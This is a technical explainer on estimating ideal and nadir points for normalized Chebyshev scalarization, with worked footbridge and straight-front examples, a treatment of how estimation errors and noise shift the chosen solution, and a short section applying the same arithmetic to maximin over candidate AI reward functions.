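# Estimating the ideal and nadir points for Chebyshev scalarization, and what it implies for worst-case optimization over reward hypotheses

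## What are the ideal point, the nadir point and Chebyshev scalarization?

Multi-objective optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choices involving several goals, which usually conflict. *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) gives examples from buying a house to designing bridges, spacecraft structures and camera lenses. One way to handle such a problem is scalarization, which combines all the objectives into a single number and minimizes it. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) minimizes the largest shortfall of any objective from its best possible value. The objectives often come in different units, so the method needs a scale for each of them, usually set by two reference points, the ideal point and the nadir point. The same arithmetic applies to the newer problem of choosing behavior for an AI system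 when several candidate reward functions conflict.

### Five designs and four reference points

Suppose an engineer has to pick a prefabricated span for a footbridge. The span should be cheap, and it should also be light because the crane on site is small. Five designs meet the building code, so they are the feasible solutions.

| Design | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | 900 kg |
| B | $38,000 | 700 kg |
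| C | $50,000 | 400 kg |
| D | $60,000 | 400 kg |
| E | $55,000 | 1,000 kg |

Lower is better in both columns, and for every objective from here on. We can discard E because A is both cheaper and lighter, and D because C weighs the same and costs $10,000 less. Among the remaining designs, A, B and C, any design that is cheaper than another is also heavier.

A, B and C are Pareto-optimal. A solution is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible solution does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The objective values of all such solutions form the Pareto front. A looser notion, weak Pareto optimality, also matters a good deal for Chebyshev scalarization. A solution is weakly Pareto-optimal when no other feasible solution beats it on every objective. D is a poor choice, but it is weakly Pareto-optimal because nothing on the list weighs less than 400 kg, so nothing beats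 it on both objectives.

The ideal point consists of the best value that each objective can reach on its own, here $20,000 and 400 kg. No single design has both values. If one did, there would be nothing to trade off, so Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000) exclude this case by assumption at the start of *Nadir Values*. A utopian point is slightly better than the ideal point on every objective, say $19,700 and 395 kg. A later proof depends on this small margin.

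The nadir point consists of the worst value of each objective among the Pareto-optimal solutions. For the footbridge, these values are $50,000, from C, and 900 kg, from A. The feasible-worst point, sometimes called the worst objective vector, consists of the worst values among all feasible solutions. For the footbridge, it lies at $60,000 and 1,000 kg because it includes D and E, which are not Pareto-optimal.

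With five designs on a list, anyone can see which ones to leave out. Usually the list is implicit and far longer. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl work through a small network in which every link carries three separate costs, and the task is to pick links that connect all the nodes without forming a loop. Eight of the possible choices are Pareto-optimal. Their ideal point is (4, 3, 2) and their nadir point is (11, 8, 7), while the feasible-worst point is (11, 9, 8). On the first cost the last two points agree. On the other two the feasible-worst point is too high by one unit, against true Pareto ranges of five. (The Pareto range of an objective is the distance between its ideal and its nadir value.)

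The ideal values are much easier to find than the nadir values, because they take only one ordinary minimization per objective. To find a nadir value, one must maximize the objective over only the Pareto-optimal solutions, which are not known at the outset. This is a hard problem when there are three or more objectives. In *A Hybrid Integrated Multi-Objective Optimization Procedure for Estimating Nadir Point*, Deb, Miettinen and Sharma (2009) stress that maximizing each objective separately is not a substitute. Doing so gives the feasible-worst point, which differs from the nadir point even in a two-objective example they draw.

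Together, the ideal and nadir points give exact bounds on the Pareto front. A decision maker can use these bounds to see how much each objective varies across the front, and an algorithm can use them to restrict its search to a box. The two points also make it possible to normalize each objective by subtracting its ideal value and dividing by its range over the Pareto front.

### The formula

Write f_i(x) for the value of objective i at solution x, a_i for its ideal value, b_i for its nadir value and w_i for a positive weight. Chebyshev scalarization in its normalized form is then:

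minimize over x the maximum over i of w_i (f_i(x) − a_i) / (b_i − a_i)

The numerator is the shortfall in the objective's own units, such as dollars above the cheapest design or kilograms above the lightest. Dividing by b_i − a_i turns it into a unitless fraction of the Pareto range. On this scale 0 is the best attainable value and 1 is the worst value among Pareto-optimal solutions, so only a dominated solution can score above 1, as D does on cost (1.33). If the range is zero, the division is undefined, but then all Pareto-optimal solutions have the same value on that objective, so it cannot help to choose among them.

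The weights set how much a given fraction of one objective's range matters relative to the same fraction of another's. If cost has twice the weight of mass, then overspending by half the cost range counts as much as being too heavy by the full mass range. Finally, taking the maximum keeps only the largest weighted shortfall.

For the footbridge, A has a shortfall of 0 on cost and 1 on weight, B has 0.6 on each, and C has 1 on cost and 0 on weight. If the two objectives are weighted equally, the largest shortfalls are 1, 0.6 and 1, and the two dominated designs do worse still, so Chebyshev scalarization selects B.

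Without the division, the result depends on the unit used for cost, because dollars and kilograms have no common scale. Measured in dollars and kilograms, the largest shortfall is 500 for A (all of it weight), 18,000 for B and 30,000 for C, so A comes out best and weight hardly affects the result. If the same costs are measured in thousands of dollars, the largest shortfalls become 500 for A, 300 for B and 30 for C, so C comes out best even though the designs haven't changed.

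Choosing the wrong range causes a subtler problem. In the network example, equal weights and the true nadir point give the solution with costs (8, 5, 4) a largest normalized shortfall of 4/7, narrowly better than the 3/5 for (6, 5, 5). Dividing by the feasible ranges instead would reverse the order, because 3/5 would shrink to 3/6.

Some texts leave the normalization out of the formula. Li (2024), in *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, writes the weighted Chebyshev function as the maximum of w_i |f_i(x) − z_i|, where z is an estimate of the ideal point that the algorithm takes from its current set of candidate solutions. Only the ratio w_i / (b_i − a_i) affects the answer in the normalized version, so dividing each weight by the Pareto range b_i − a_i reproduces that version in Li's notation. The Pareto range therefore acts as a weight that the user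 did not deliberately set.

There is some disagreement on how much this matters. Andrzej Wierzbicki, a systems scientist who developed related methods at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, advises in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* using scales on which the attainable values of all objectives have roughly equal ranges. But he calls it an error to treat the choice of scale as equivalent to a choice of weights, because he expects people to look at a proposed solution, say what they would rather have, and get another proposal. An awkward scale then probably adds a few rounds and does little other harm. That defense seems fair for an interactive procedure, but it does not help someone who fixes the weights in advance and runs the optimization once.

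### Which solutions the weights can reach

With suitable weights, Chebyshev scalarization can reach any weakly Pareto-optimal solution. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl state and prove this result in a few lines. Let u be a utopian point. A feasible solution is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it minimizes the maximum over i of w_i (f_i(x) − u_i) for some positive weights w_i.

To prove one direction, suppose a solution y minimizes this maximum for some positive weights but is not weakly Pareto-optimal. Then some other feasible x is strictly better than y on every objective. Subtracting u_i and multiplying by a positive weight preserves each of those inequalities, so every weighted shortfall is smaller for x than for y, and therefore the largest is too. This contradicts the assumption that y minimizes the maximum.

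For the other direction, suppose y is weakly Pareto-optimal and each weight is w_i = 1 / (f_i(y) − u_i). Every weighted shortfall at y then equals 1, so the maximum is 1. If some x had a maximum below 1, then f_i(x) − u_i would be smaller than f_i(y) − u_i for every i, and x would be better than y on every objective, contradicting weak Pareto optimality. So y minimizes the maximum weighted shortfall. The utopian margin keeps these weights finite. If the proof used the ideal point a instead of u, f_i(y) − a_i would be zero for any y that attains the best value of objective i, and computing w_i would require dividing by zero.

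The theorem still holds after dividing by the Pareto ranges, since positive weights divided by positive ranges are still positive. Normalization therefore doesn't change which solutions are reachable for some weights, but it affects which of them a given set of weights produces. The accuracy of the ideal and nadir points thus matters in practice once someone chooses equal weights and intends them to give the objectives equal importance.

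The weighted sum, an older and simpler scalarization, has no comparable guarantee. It multiplies each objective by a weight and minimizes the total. With weight w on the normalized footbridge cost and 1 − w on the normalized kilograms, A's total is 1 − w, C's is w, and B's is always 0.6. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so A or C always has a lower total than B. No choice of weights selects B, though B is Pareto-optimal and may be the design the engineer likes best. Using the original dollars and kilograms does not change this, because a change of units only rescales the weights.

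On a plot of cost against weight, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimizing the sum means sliding that line toward the low-cost, low-weight corner until it is about to leave the feasible points. If the front bulges toward that corner, any part of it can be the last the line touches, given the right slope. But B sits in a dent, behind the segment that joins A and C, so the line touches one of those two last. A front with such dents is called nonconvex. Points with the same Chebyshev value form a right-angled corner instead of a line. Minimizing that value means growing a box from the reference point until it first touches a feasible solution. The scalarization weights set the box's proportions, and its corner can fit into a dent.

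Wierzbicki gives a similar geometric description, in which conditions based on weighting coefficients support the set of attainable values with a flat plane, while his own conditions use a cone and stay valid when that set is not convex. He also cites a case from control engineering in which using weighting coefficients to scan an irregular front could lead to "disastrous results".

### Ties, and a small extra sum

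The theorem guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, so it doesn't rule out design D, which weighs the same as C but costs $10,000 more. D falls short of the utopian point of $19,700 and 395 kg by $40,300 and 5 kg. The proof's method gives the weights 1/40,300 and 1/5, and with them D scores 1 on both objectives, while C scores about 0.75 on cost and 1 on weight. The scalarization counts only the largest weighted shortfall, which is 1 for both designs, so C's lower cost doesn't break the tie and an optimizer might return either.

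Only the maximum has this weakness. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl place the Chebyshev formula within compromise programming, which looks for a feasible solution as close as possible to the ideal or utopian point. One family of distances is computed by raising each shortfall to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. For any finite p of at least 1, an improvement in any single objective lowers the distance, so every minimizer is Pareto-optimal. The Chebyshev distance is the limit as p grows without bound, and its minimizers need not be Pareto-optimal. However, a unique minimizer always is, and when several minimizers tie, at least one of them is.

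The usual fix is the augmented Chebyshev function, which adds to the maximum a small constant ρ times the sum of the normalized shortfalls. If x is at least as good as y on every objective and better on at least one, then x's maximum is no larger than y's and its sum is strictly smaller, so y can't be a minimizer. D is therefore no longer a minimizer, but C still is. Deb and colleagues use this form with ρ = 0.0001. They normalize by the range of the best solutions found so far, and they measure shortfalls from a reference point that moves during their procedure, whereas the basic version uses the fixed ideal point.

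The repair has a small drawback, because it puts some Pareto-optimal designs out of reach. With two objectives and the function that Deb and colleagues use, suppose one such design is cheaper than its neighbor by a tiny fraction of the cost range and heavier by more than 10,001 times that fraction of the weight range. Switching to the neighbor raises the maximum by at most the tiny fraction, and the drop in the small sum more than offsets this, so the first design can't be reached wherever the reference point lies. On the footbridge scales, it would be less than $3 cheaper than its neighbor and 500 kg heavier, so few engineers would mind losing it.

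*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) covers reference points other than the ideal, using a general class of functions it calls achievement scalarizing functions. Wierzbicki imagines a boss who sets a target for every objective and a staff who look for the best feasible plan relative to those targets. The staff come as close as they can if the targets are out of reach, and share out the surplus if they are easy. Wierzbicki maximizes, so his inequalities need reversing here, but the results carry over. The optimum of such a function is always at least weakly Pareto-optimal. If the function follows the boss's sense of "better" exactly, any weakly Pareto-optimal outcome can be reached by moving the targets, without adjusting weights. Functions that follow it only approximately, but reward every improvement, miss a few extreme outcomes, as the augmented version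 does. By 1994 both approaches were standard enough that Miettinen's survey covered an interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure and the reference point method under separate headings.

### Rewards in place of costs

A reward hypothesis is one of several candidate reward functions that might describe what people want from an AI system. It may be a reward model, a learned function that scores behavior, usually after training on human judgments. Someone who does not know which hypothesis is right can use maximin, which chooses the behavior whose lowest score across the hypotheses is highest. Let R_j(x) be the reward that hypothesis j assigns to behavior x, and define f_j(x) = −R_j(x) so that lower is better, as in the Chebyshev formula. The ideal value of f_j then corresponds to M_j, the highest reward attainable under hypothesis j, and the nadir value corresponds to m_j, the lowest reward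 that hypothesis j assigns to any Pareto-optimal behavior. The normalized shortfall becomes (M_j − R_j(x)) / (M_j − m_j), which is one minus the normalized reward (R_j(x) − m_j) / (M_j − m_j). With equal weights, minimizing the largest shortfall is therefore the same as maximizing the lowest normalized reward, so normalized maximin and Chebyshev scalarization are the same procedure with the signs reversed. Maximin on raw rewards uses the same formula with every M_j replaced by zero and every range M_j − m_j replaced by one, which makes sense only if the reward functions already share a zero and a unit.

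## How does an error in either point change the chosen solution?

The examples so far used exact ideal and nadir points. In practice both are usually estimates, and an error in either can change the solution the optimizer returns without any warning. The size of the change is easiest to see on the straight front f1 + f2 = 1, with neither objective below 0. Each objective runs from 0 to 1 along this line, so the true ideal point is (0, 0) and the true nadir point is (1, 1). The weights are equal unless stated otherwise.

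### A wrong nadir value

Suppose the ideal point is correct and the estimated nadir values give the two objectives ranges r1 and r2. Chebyshev scalarization then minimizes the larger of f1/r1 and f2/r2. Moving along the line lowers one of these and raises the other, so the larger one is smallest where they are equal. Setting f1/r1 = f2/r2 and replacing f2 with 1 − f1 gives:

f1 = r1 / (r1 + r2) and f2 = r2 / (r1 + r2)

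Correct ranges give the solution (0.50, 0.50). Underestimating the second objective's nadir value as 0.7 moves the solution to (0.59, 0.41), which is better on the second objective and worse on the first. Overestimating it as 10 moves the solution to (0.09, 0.91), where the second objective is close to its worst value.

Overestimating an objective's nadir value hurts that objective, while underestimating it hurts the others. A larger estimated range makes the same shortfall look like a smaller fraction, so the optimal solution has more of it. With an estimated range of 10, a true shortfall of 91% looks like 9%, which matches the 9% on the first objective, so the solution appears balanced.

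The chosen solution depends only on the ratio of the two ranges. If both nadir values are ten times too high, the solution is still (0.50, 0.50). Doubling r2 moves it to (0.33, 0.67), and halving r2 moves it equally far in the opposite direction, to (0.67, 0.33).

The same derivation works for any number of objectives that sum to 1, with each objective getting a share proportional to its estimated range. With ten objectives and correct ranges, every objective has the value 0.10. Overestimating one nadir value tenfold raises that objective to 10/19, or 0.53, while the other nine improve only to 0.05 each. The affected objective becomes more than five times worse, compared with slightly less than twice as bad with two objectives. It has more room to worsen because a balanced solution with ten objectives leaves each one nearer its best value.

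### Nadir errors are changes of weight

An objective's range acts as a weight on it, so using a range of 10 where the true range is 1 has the same effect as keeping the true range and cutting the weight to a tenth. Multiplying that weight by 10 undoes the error for every solution on the front, whatever weights the user started with. A nadir error alone therefore can't make any solution unreachable, as long as the estimated ranges stay positive.

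Designers of evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection, also use this relationship. Many of these algorithms use a set of weight vectors at once to cover the front. In *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, He, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021) illustrate that rescaling the weight vectors leads to the same solutions as normalizing the objectives, and describe the two as having almost the same effect in practice.

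Anyone who can compute the factor of 10 needed to correct the error through the weights already knows the true nadir value. But a person who sees (0.09, 0.91) and finds it lopsided can raise the second weight until the balance looks right, without learning the true range. Wierzbicki's relaxed view of scales relies on this kind of repeated adjustment, which requires somebody to recognize that the result is lopsided. This is harder with ten objectives than with two.

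### A wrong ideal value

Now let the nadir point be correct and put the second ideal value at a instead of 0. The error enters twice, because a is subtracted in the numerator and also changes the range to 1 − a. The two normalized shortfalls are equal when f1 = (f2 − a) / (1 − a), and solving this along the line gives:

f1 = (1 − a) / (2 − a)

Estimating the second objective's ideal value as −0.5 gives the solution (0.60, 0.40), and estimating it as 0.2 gives (0.44, 0.56). An estimate that is too low makes the second objective look further from its best than it is, so the chosen solution favors that objective, while an estimate that is too high makes it look nearly satisfied.

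An error in the ideal value also changes the range, which has an opposite effect that never outweighs the shift itself. With a = −0.5, the range grows from 1 to 1.5, which on its own would give the second objective less weight, as an overestimated nadir value does. However, a solution at the nadir value still scores exactly 1, and every better solution scores closer to 1 than before. At f2 = 0.5, for example, the normalized shortfall rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

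Reweighting cannot repair an ideal error in general, because an ideal error moves the point where the score is 0, while a weight, like a nadir error, only rescales the shortfall. The correction depends on the solution the user is trying to recover, so no single factor works for all of them. With a = −0.5, the user must multiply the second weight by 0.75 to recover (0.50, 0.50), by 0.43 to recover (0.80, 0.20), and by 0.92 to recover (0.20, 0.80).

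If the estimate of the ideal point is too low, some choice of weights can still correct for it, because the estimate is a valid utopian point and the reachability theorem from Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl still applies. An estimate that is too high breaks this guarantee. For example, if the second objective's ideal value is estimated as 0.2, the weight from their proof becomes 1 / (f2 − 0.2), which is negative for any solution with f2 below 0.2.

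No choice of positive weights selects a solution with f2 below 0.2. The shortfall on the second objective is −0.1 at (0.90, 0.10) and 0 at (0.80, 0.20), so in both cases the first objective has the larger weighted shortfall and determines the score. The second solution scores better because its f1 is 0.80 rather than 0.90. The same comparison rules out every other solution with f2 below 0.2, since reducing f2 past that value does not improve the score. Even (0.80, 0.20) scores worse than solutions with slightly lower f1 and slightly higher f2, so raising the second weight moves the choice closer to (0.80, 0.20) without reaching it.

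Li's version of the formula uses absolute differences, but this does not help on this Pareto front. It penalizes f2 = 0.1 as much as f2 = 0.3, because both are 0.1 away from the estimate of 0.2. On a front with gaps, the signed version can still reach one of the solutions that beat the estimate, but only the one among them with the lowest f1.

Setting the ideal value well below any plausible estimate as a precaution does modest harm with two objectives but substantial harm with ten. With ten, if one ideal value is 0.1 too low, that objective moves from 0.10 to 0.02 in the chosen solution. Once the error exceeds 0.125, the objective reaches its true minimum of 0 and still has the largest normalized shortfall. The maximum then depends on that objective alone, and the scalarization no longer properly distinguishes between solutions that differ in the other nine. With an ideal value of −0.5,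 any solution with that objective at 0 and none of the others above 0.33 gets the same score.

The relative effect of small errors in the two points depends on where the chosen solution lies. Differentiating the normalized shortfall (f − a) / (b − a) shows that the effect of an ideal error is proportional to the distance from f to the nadir value b, while the effect of a nadir error is proportional to the distance from f to the ideal value a. The two effects are equal at the midpoint of the range. At 0.10, where the ten-objective solution lies, a small ideal error has nine times the effect of a nadir error of the same size. Setting one nadir value 0.2 too high moves the objective from 0.10 to 0.12, while setting the ideal value 0.2 too high moves it to 0.27. However, nadir values are much harder to find, so their errors can easily be larger.

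### The shape of the front

When the ideal point is correct, the chosen solution lies where a ray from the ideal point crosses the front, and the estimated ranges set the ray's direction. A range error rotates the ray. How far the solution then moves depends on the front's distance from the ideal point and its slope at the crossing.

Two curved fronts with the same ideal and nadir points as the straight line show how the front's shape matters. The quarter circle f1² + f2² = 1 bulges away from the ideal point, and its balanced solution is (0.71, 0.71). The curve √f1 + √f2 = 1 bulges toward the ideal point, and its balanced solution is (0.25, 0.25). Overestimating the second range by 10% worsens f2 by 0.033 on the circle, 0.024 on the line and 0.012 on the inward curve. So small range errors change the solution less when the front comes close to the ideal point, but ideal errors change it more.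 At (0.25, 0.25), a small ideal error moves the solution three times as far as an equal nadir error, while on the circle the nadir error has the larger effect.

The slope of the front determines how much an error changes each objective. Suppose the balanced solution is again (0.50, 0.50), but improving f1 by one unit there worsens f2 by nine. Overestimating the range of f2 by 10% then worsens f2 by about 0.045 and improves f1 by only about 0.005. On a front with the opposite slope, the same error worsens f2 very little and improves f1 noticeably.

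If the front consists of separate points, an error may leave the chosen solution unchanged until it passes a threshold. In the footbridge example, the true nadir weight is 900 kg, and design B is chosen for any estimate between 700 kg and about 1,230 kg. Below that range C is chosen, and above it A is. Replacing the nadir point with the feasible-worst point still selects B, whereas the same substitution reversed the order of two solutions in the network example.

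### When an estimated range is close to zero

As r2 approaches zero, so does r2 / (r1 + r2), and the objective with the tiny estimated range almost entirely determines the choice. At r2 = 0.01, the chosen point on the straight front is (0.99, 0.01). At r2 = 0, dividing by the estimated range is undefined. He et al. describe how this can happen in an evolutionary algorithm when the population contains only one nondominated solution, because the estimated ideal and nadir points may then coincide.

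Their survey lists several fixes, which behave very differently on the straight front when the second objective's true range is 1 but its estimated range is zero. The most common fix adds a small constant to each range. A constant of one millionth avoids division by zero, but the second objective still determines the choice almost completely. With a constant of 1, the ranges become 2 and 1 and the choice is (0.67, 0.33). In experiments cited in the survey, which tried constants from 10⁻¹² to 1, the right constant depended on the problem. It also depends on the unit, because adding 1 triples a range of 0.5 tonnes but barely changes the same range expressed as 500 kilograms.

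Another fix gives every solution the same tiny normalized value on an objective whose estimated range falls below 10⁻¹⁰. That objective then no longer affects the choice, which moves to the opposite end of the front, (0, 1). This is right if the objective does not vary among Pareto-optimal solutions and badly wrong if the estimate is at fault, but the rule does not distinguish these cases. A third algorithm replaces a vanishing range with 1, which restores (0.50, 0.50) here only because the true range is 1.

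Another rule normalizes only when the largest range is less than 20 times the smallest. This switches normalization off when an estimate collapses, but also when the objectives' actual scales differ greatly and they most need normalizing. The footbridge ranges are $30,000 and 500 kg, a ratio of 60, so this rule would skip normalization and select A. These rules come from algorithms that can revise their estimates as they run, so a crude fix may only need to work for a few rounds of bad estimates. When someone optimizes only once, the fix can determine which solution they choose.

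### What published measurements capture

Closed-form derivations like the ones above are hard to find in the literature, which mostly studies normalization by running evolutionary algorithms on test problems. However, *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (Mogami and Tanabe, 2026) includes an example that allows a direct check. The paper considers algorithms that search only the part of the front a decision maker cares about. The decision maker names a reference point of desired values, and one way to locate the region is to minimize the largest weighted difference from that point. In the example, the reference point is (0.4, 6) and the front is a straight line from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0), so the second objective's range is ten times the first's.

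Without normalization, the preferred region lies around (0.0, 5.0). With the true ranges, it moves to about (0.15, 3.5). This matches the calculation on the normalized scale, where the chosen solution (0.3, 0.7) beats the reference point (0.8, 1.2) by 0.5 on both objectives.

Leaving out normalization amounts to assuming equal ranges, which understates the second range tenfold relative to the first. Measured from the ideal point, that error would favor the second objective and give roughly (0.45, 0.45). Here the second objective instead ends up at its worst value, because the reference value of 6 is worse than anything on the front. Every solution therefore beats it, and the maximum corresponds to the smallest surplus. In raw units the second objective's surplus is never below 1 while the first's is never above 0.4, so the first objective alone determines the solution. An underestimated range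 thus favors its own objective when solutions fall short of the reference point and disfavors it when they beat that point, so anyone who uses a reference point other than the ideal point needs to know which case applies.

Of the ten earlier studies that Mogami and Tanabe tabulate, four define the region on normalized objectives and six on raw ones. A region defined purely by Pareto dominance contains the same solutions either way, because dominance compares solutions on each objective separately.

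Measuring how accurate the estimates are is a separate problem. He and colleagues listed the lack of a metric for the effect of normalization among the field's open problems. *Metric for evaluating normalization methods in multiobjective optimization*, a paper at the 2021 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference, proposed one and used it to compare three popular normalization methods on fronts of different shapes. Its metric is probably the objective range error that Tanabe takes from earlier work in *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023). This error is the standard deviation, across the objectives, of the ratio of estimated range to true range. Tanabe also uses two squared errors, one for the ideal point and one for the nadir point. Each divides the difference between the estimated and true values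 by the true range for every objective, then sums the squares.

The table shows these measures for the straight front. The first objective's estimates are correct in every row, and the standard deviation divides by the number of objectives.

| Estimated ideal and nadir value of f2 | Objective range error | Sum of the two squared errors | Chosen solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) |
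| 0 and 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.09 | (0.59, 0.41) |
| 0 and 10 | 4.5 | 81 | (0.09, 0.91) |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.81 | (0.91, 0.09) |
| −0.5 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 0.2 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.08 | (0.40, 0.60) |

The objective range error is zero whenever all the ranges are wrong by the same factor. This is appropriate, because such an error does not change the chosen solution if the ideal point is correct. The squared errors, by contrast, would total 162 if both nadir values were estimated as 10, even though the chosen solution would stay the same.

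But the range error treats over- and underestimates unequally. Nadir estimates of 10 and 0.1 displace the solution by the same distance, yet the range error is ten times larger for 10. Taking logarithms of the ratios before computing the standard deviation would be fairer. The range error has a more serious flaw in the last row, where it is zero because both points are too high by the same amount and the range is still correct. The chosen solution there is worse than in the row above, where the range is wrong.

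For the algorithms in Tanabe's experiments, that gap does not matter. They measure from the decision maker's reference point and normalize that point with the same estimates, so the ideal value cancels out of the numerator and the estimates matter only through the range. This helps make sense of Tanabe's finding that estimating both points from the current population gave the least accurate ideal point of the three methods tested but, in many cases, the lowest range error. A low range error still did not reliably lead to the best final solutions. No method was clearly best, and the one that did relatively well kept an archive of extreme solutions from earlier in the search, although its nadir estimates were often the least accurate of the three.

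## How is the ideal point estimated, and in which direction does it err?

The direct way to find the ideal point is to minimize each objective separately. On some problems, such as linear ones, a solver can prove that it has reached the minimum, so the ideal value is exact. On harder problems, the solver may only return the best solution it has found. *Multi-start Optimization Method via Scalarization based on Target Point-based Tchebycheff Distance* (Nagakane, Nomura and Ono, 2025) minimizes each objective with a natural evolution strategy, which samples candidates from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts it toward the better ones.

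Most evolutionary algorithms skip these separate runs and use a running estimate, the lowest value of each objective seen so far. This takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm has to compute the values anyway. He et al. distinguish two versions. One keeps the lowest value since the start of the search, and the other takes the lowest value among the current population and its new offspring. The second version can get worse over time, because some algorithms discard the solution that had the lowest value. This can happen in MOEA/D, a popular algorithm that splits a problem into many scalarized problems with different weights and solves them together, so the first version is more accurate there.

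### Incomplete search makes the estimate too high

With exact evaluations, both the direct and the running method can overestimate the ideal value but never underestimate it, because every solution they evaluate is feasible and so can't have an objective value below the true minimum. Any error therefore makes the estimate pessimistic about what the objective can reach, and further search can reduce that error. Some solvers, such as branch-and-bound methods, also report a proven lower bound when they stop early, so the ideal value lies between that bound and the estimate.

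The size of the error depends on how easily the search reaches the ends of the Pareto front. He and colleagues say the running estimate gets close to the true ideal point very quickly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that this holds only on simple problems. They plotted 10,000 random solutions for each of three problems. On DTLZ2, a standard synthetic benchmark, the solutions spread widely enough to give a good estimate. On a truss design problem, they cluster toward the middle of the front and miss both ends. On a knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items within capacity limits, they lie far from the front and cover little of its width.

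A small example from the same paper shows how severe this can be. Two variables x1 and x2 range from 0 to 1, and the objectives are f1 = x1 + x2^0.3 and f2 = 1 − x1 + x2^0.3. The front is the line f1 + f2 = 1, where x2 is zero, and the true ideal point is (0, 0). But x2^0.3 falls below 0.1 only when x2 is below about 0.0005, so few random solutions come close to the front. A random solution has f1 below 0.1 with a probability of about 1 in 93,000. If the exponent were 1 instead of 0.3, the probability would be 1 in 200. In a variant that also crowds solutions toward the middle of the front, it drops to about 1 in 28 million. An evolutionary algorithm does much better than random sampling, but it usually starts from a random sample and has to search outward from there.

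The error can also differ between objectives. He and colleagues listed this difference as worth investigating because it distorts the estimated ranges even when the nadir point is exact. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which the population finds the ideal value of the first objective but not of the second, because only the second gets worse with distance from the front.

Standard benchmarks can hide such failures. In many of them, an objective reaches its minimum when a variable is at the edge of its permitted range. Algorithms often move out-of-range values back to the edge, so they can find the minimum almost by accident. Zheng and colleagues show a case where NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, finds one objective's minimum this way without fully exploring the nearby part of the front.

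To address this, Zheng and colleagues return to direct search. Their add-on runs a separate search for each objective alongside the main algorithm, using a weighted sum with nearly all the weight on that objective, and passes the solutions to the main population. They added it to three evolutionary algorithms and tested them on 16 new problems with controlled biases and 55 existing ones. They report more accurate ideal points and better coverage of the front, even though the extra searches used part of the main algorithm's computing budget. *Improvement of reference points for decomposition based multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2017) had already tried minimizing each objective individually, with promising results, but the method needed further development.

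Better coverage is plausible because MOEA/D also uses the estimate to guide its search. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Overcoming Local Optima in Complex Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that the traditional choice of reference point causes much of the algorithm's tendency to get stuck in local optima and lose diversity on irregular fronts.

### Noise makes the estimate too low

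The error is one-sided only if each evaluation returns the true objective value. Simulations with random inputs, physical measurements and human ratings are usually noisy. Even if the noise averages zero, the lowest of many noisy values is on average below the candidates' true minimum, because taking the minimum favors candidates whose errors happened to be negative.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the evaluation noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 of the Pareto range. A single evaluation falls more than 0.25 of the range below the true value 0.6% of the time, but at least one of 100 does 46% of the time. On average, the lowest of the 100 evaluations is about 0.25 of the range below the true value. This gap would be 0.15 with 10 candidates, 0.32 with 1,000, and 0.39 with 10,000.

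This bias grows slowly but never levels off, so a longer search reduces the pessimistic error and increases the optimistic one. The historical minimum is affected most, because one lucky evaluation stays in the estimate for the rest of the run. The current-population minimum can recover once the algorithm discards or re-evaluates the lucky candidate, so noise may well reverse the usual ranking of the two. He et al. do not discuss noise in their review of ideal point estimators.

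The bias is smaller when the candidates' true values differ. If these values also vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of 100 noisy values is on average 0.35 below the candidates' mean and the best true value is 0.25 below it, so the estimate is too low by 0.10. However, the candidate with the lowest noisy value is usually not the best one, and its true value is on average only 0.18 below the mean.

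A correction that needs few extra evaluations is therefore to evaluate the apparent winner again several times and discard the value that made it win. The average of the new values is an unbiased estimate of what that candidate achieves. As an estimate of the ideal value, it would be 0.07 too high on average in this example, so the expected error is pessimistic again. Averaging 25 evaluations of every candidate also works, but it takes 25 times as many evaluations and still leaves an optimistic bias of 0.05 when all 100 candidates are equally good. Repetition only removes errors that change between evaluations, so it doesn't help when a flawed reward model consistently overrates some behavior.

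### Subtracting an offset

When evaluations are exact, practitioners often subtract a positive offset from the running estimate to correct its upward error. If the offset exceeds the error, the result is a utopian point, which restores the reachability guarantee.

With equal weights, though, subtracting the same offset from every normalized objective doesn't change the choice, because it adds the same constant to every shortfall and leaves the solutions in the same order. In the earlier example, where an ideal value of 0.2 instead of 0 moved the choice to (0.44, 0.56), no common offset moves it back. Correcting errors that differ between objectives takes different offsets, and setting those requires some knowledge of the errors.

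When the weights are unequal, an offset exaggerates them. Take the straight front f1 + f2 = 1 with weights w and 1 − w, and subtract ε from both true ideal values. The chosen solution has:

f1 = 1 − w + (1 − 2w)ε

If this is outside [0, 1], the solution is the nearer end of the front. With w = 0.6, f1 is 0.40 with no offset, 0.30 with an offset of 0.5, and 0 with an offset of 2.

On this front, with an offset of ε, only a fraction 1/(1 + 2ε) of MOEA/D's evenly spaced weights lead to separate solutions, and the rest lead to one of the two ends. The fraction is 83% for an offset of 0.1, 33% for 1 and 9% for 5. This wastes weights if the population already covers the front. If it doesn't, the offset directs more of the search toward the ends, where the objectives reach their ideal values.

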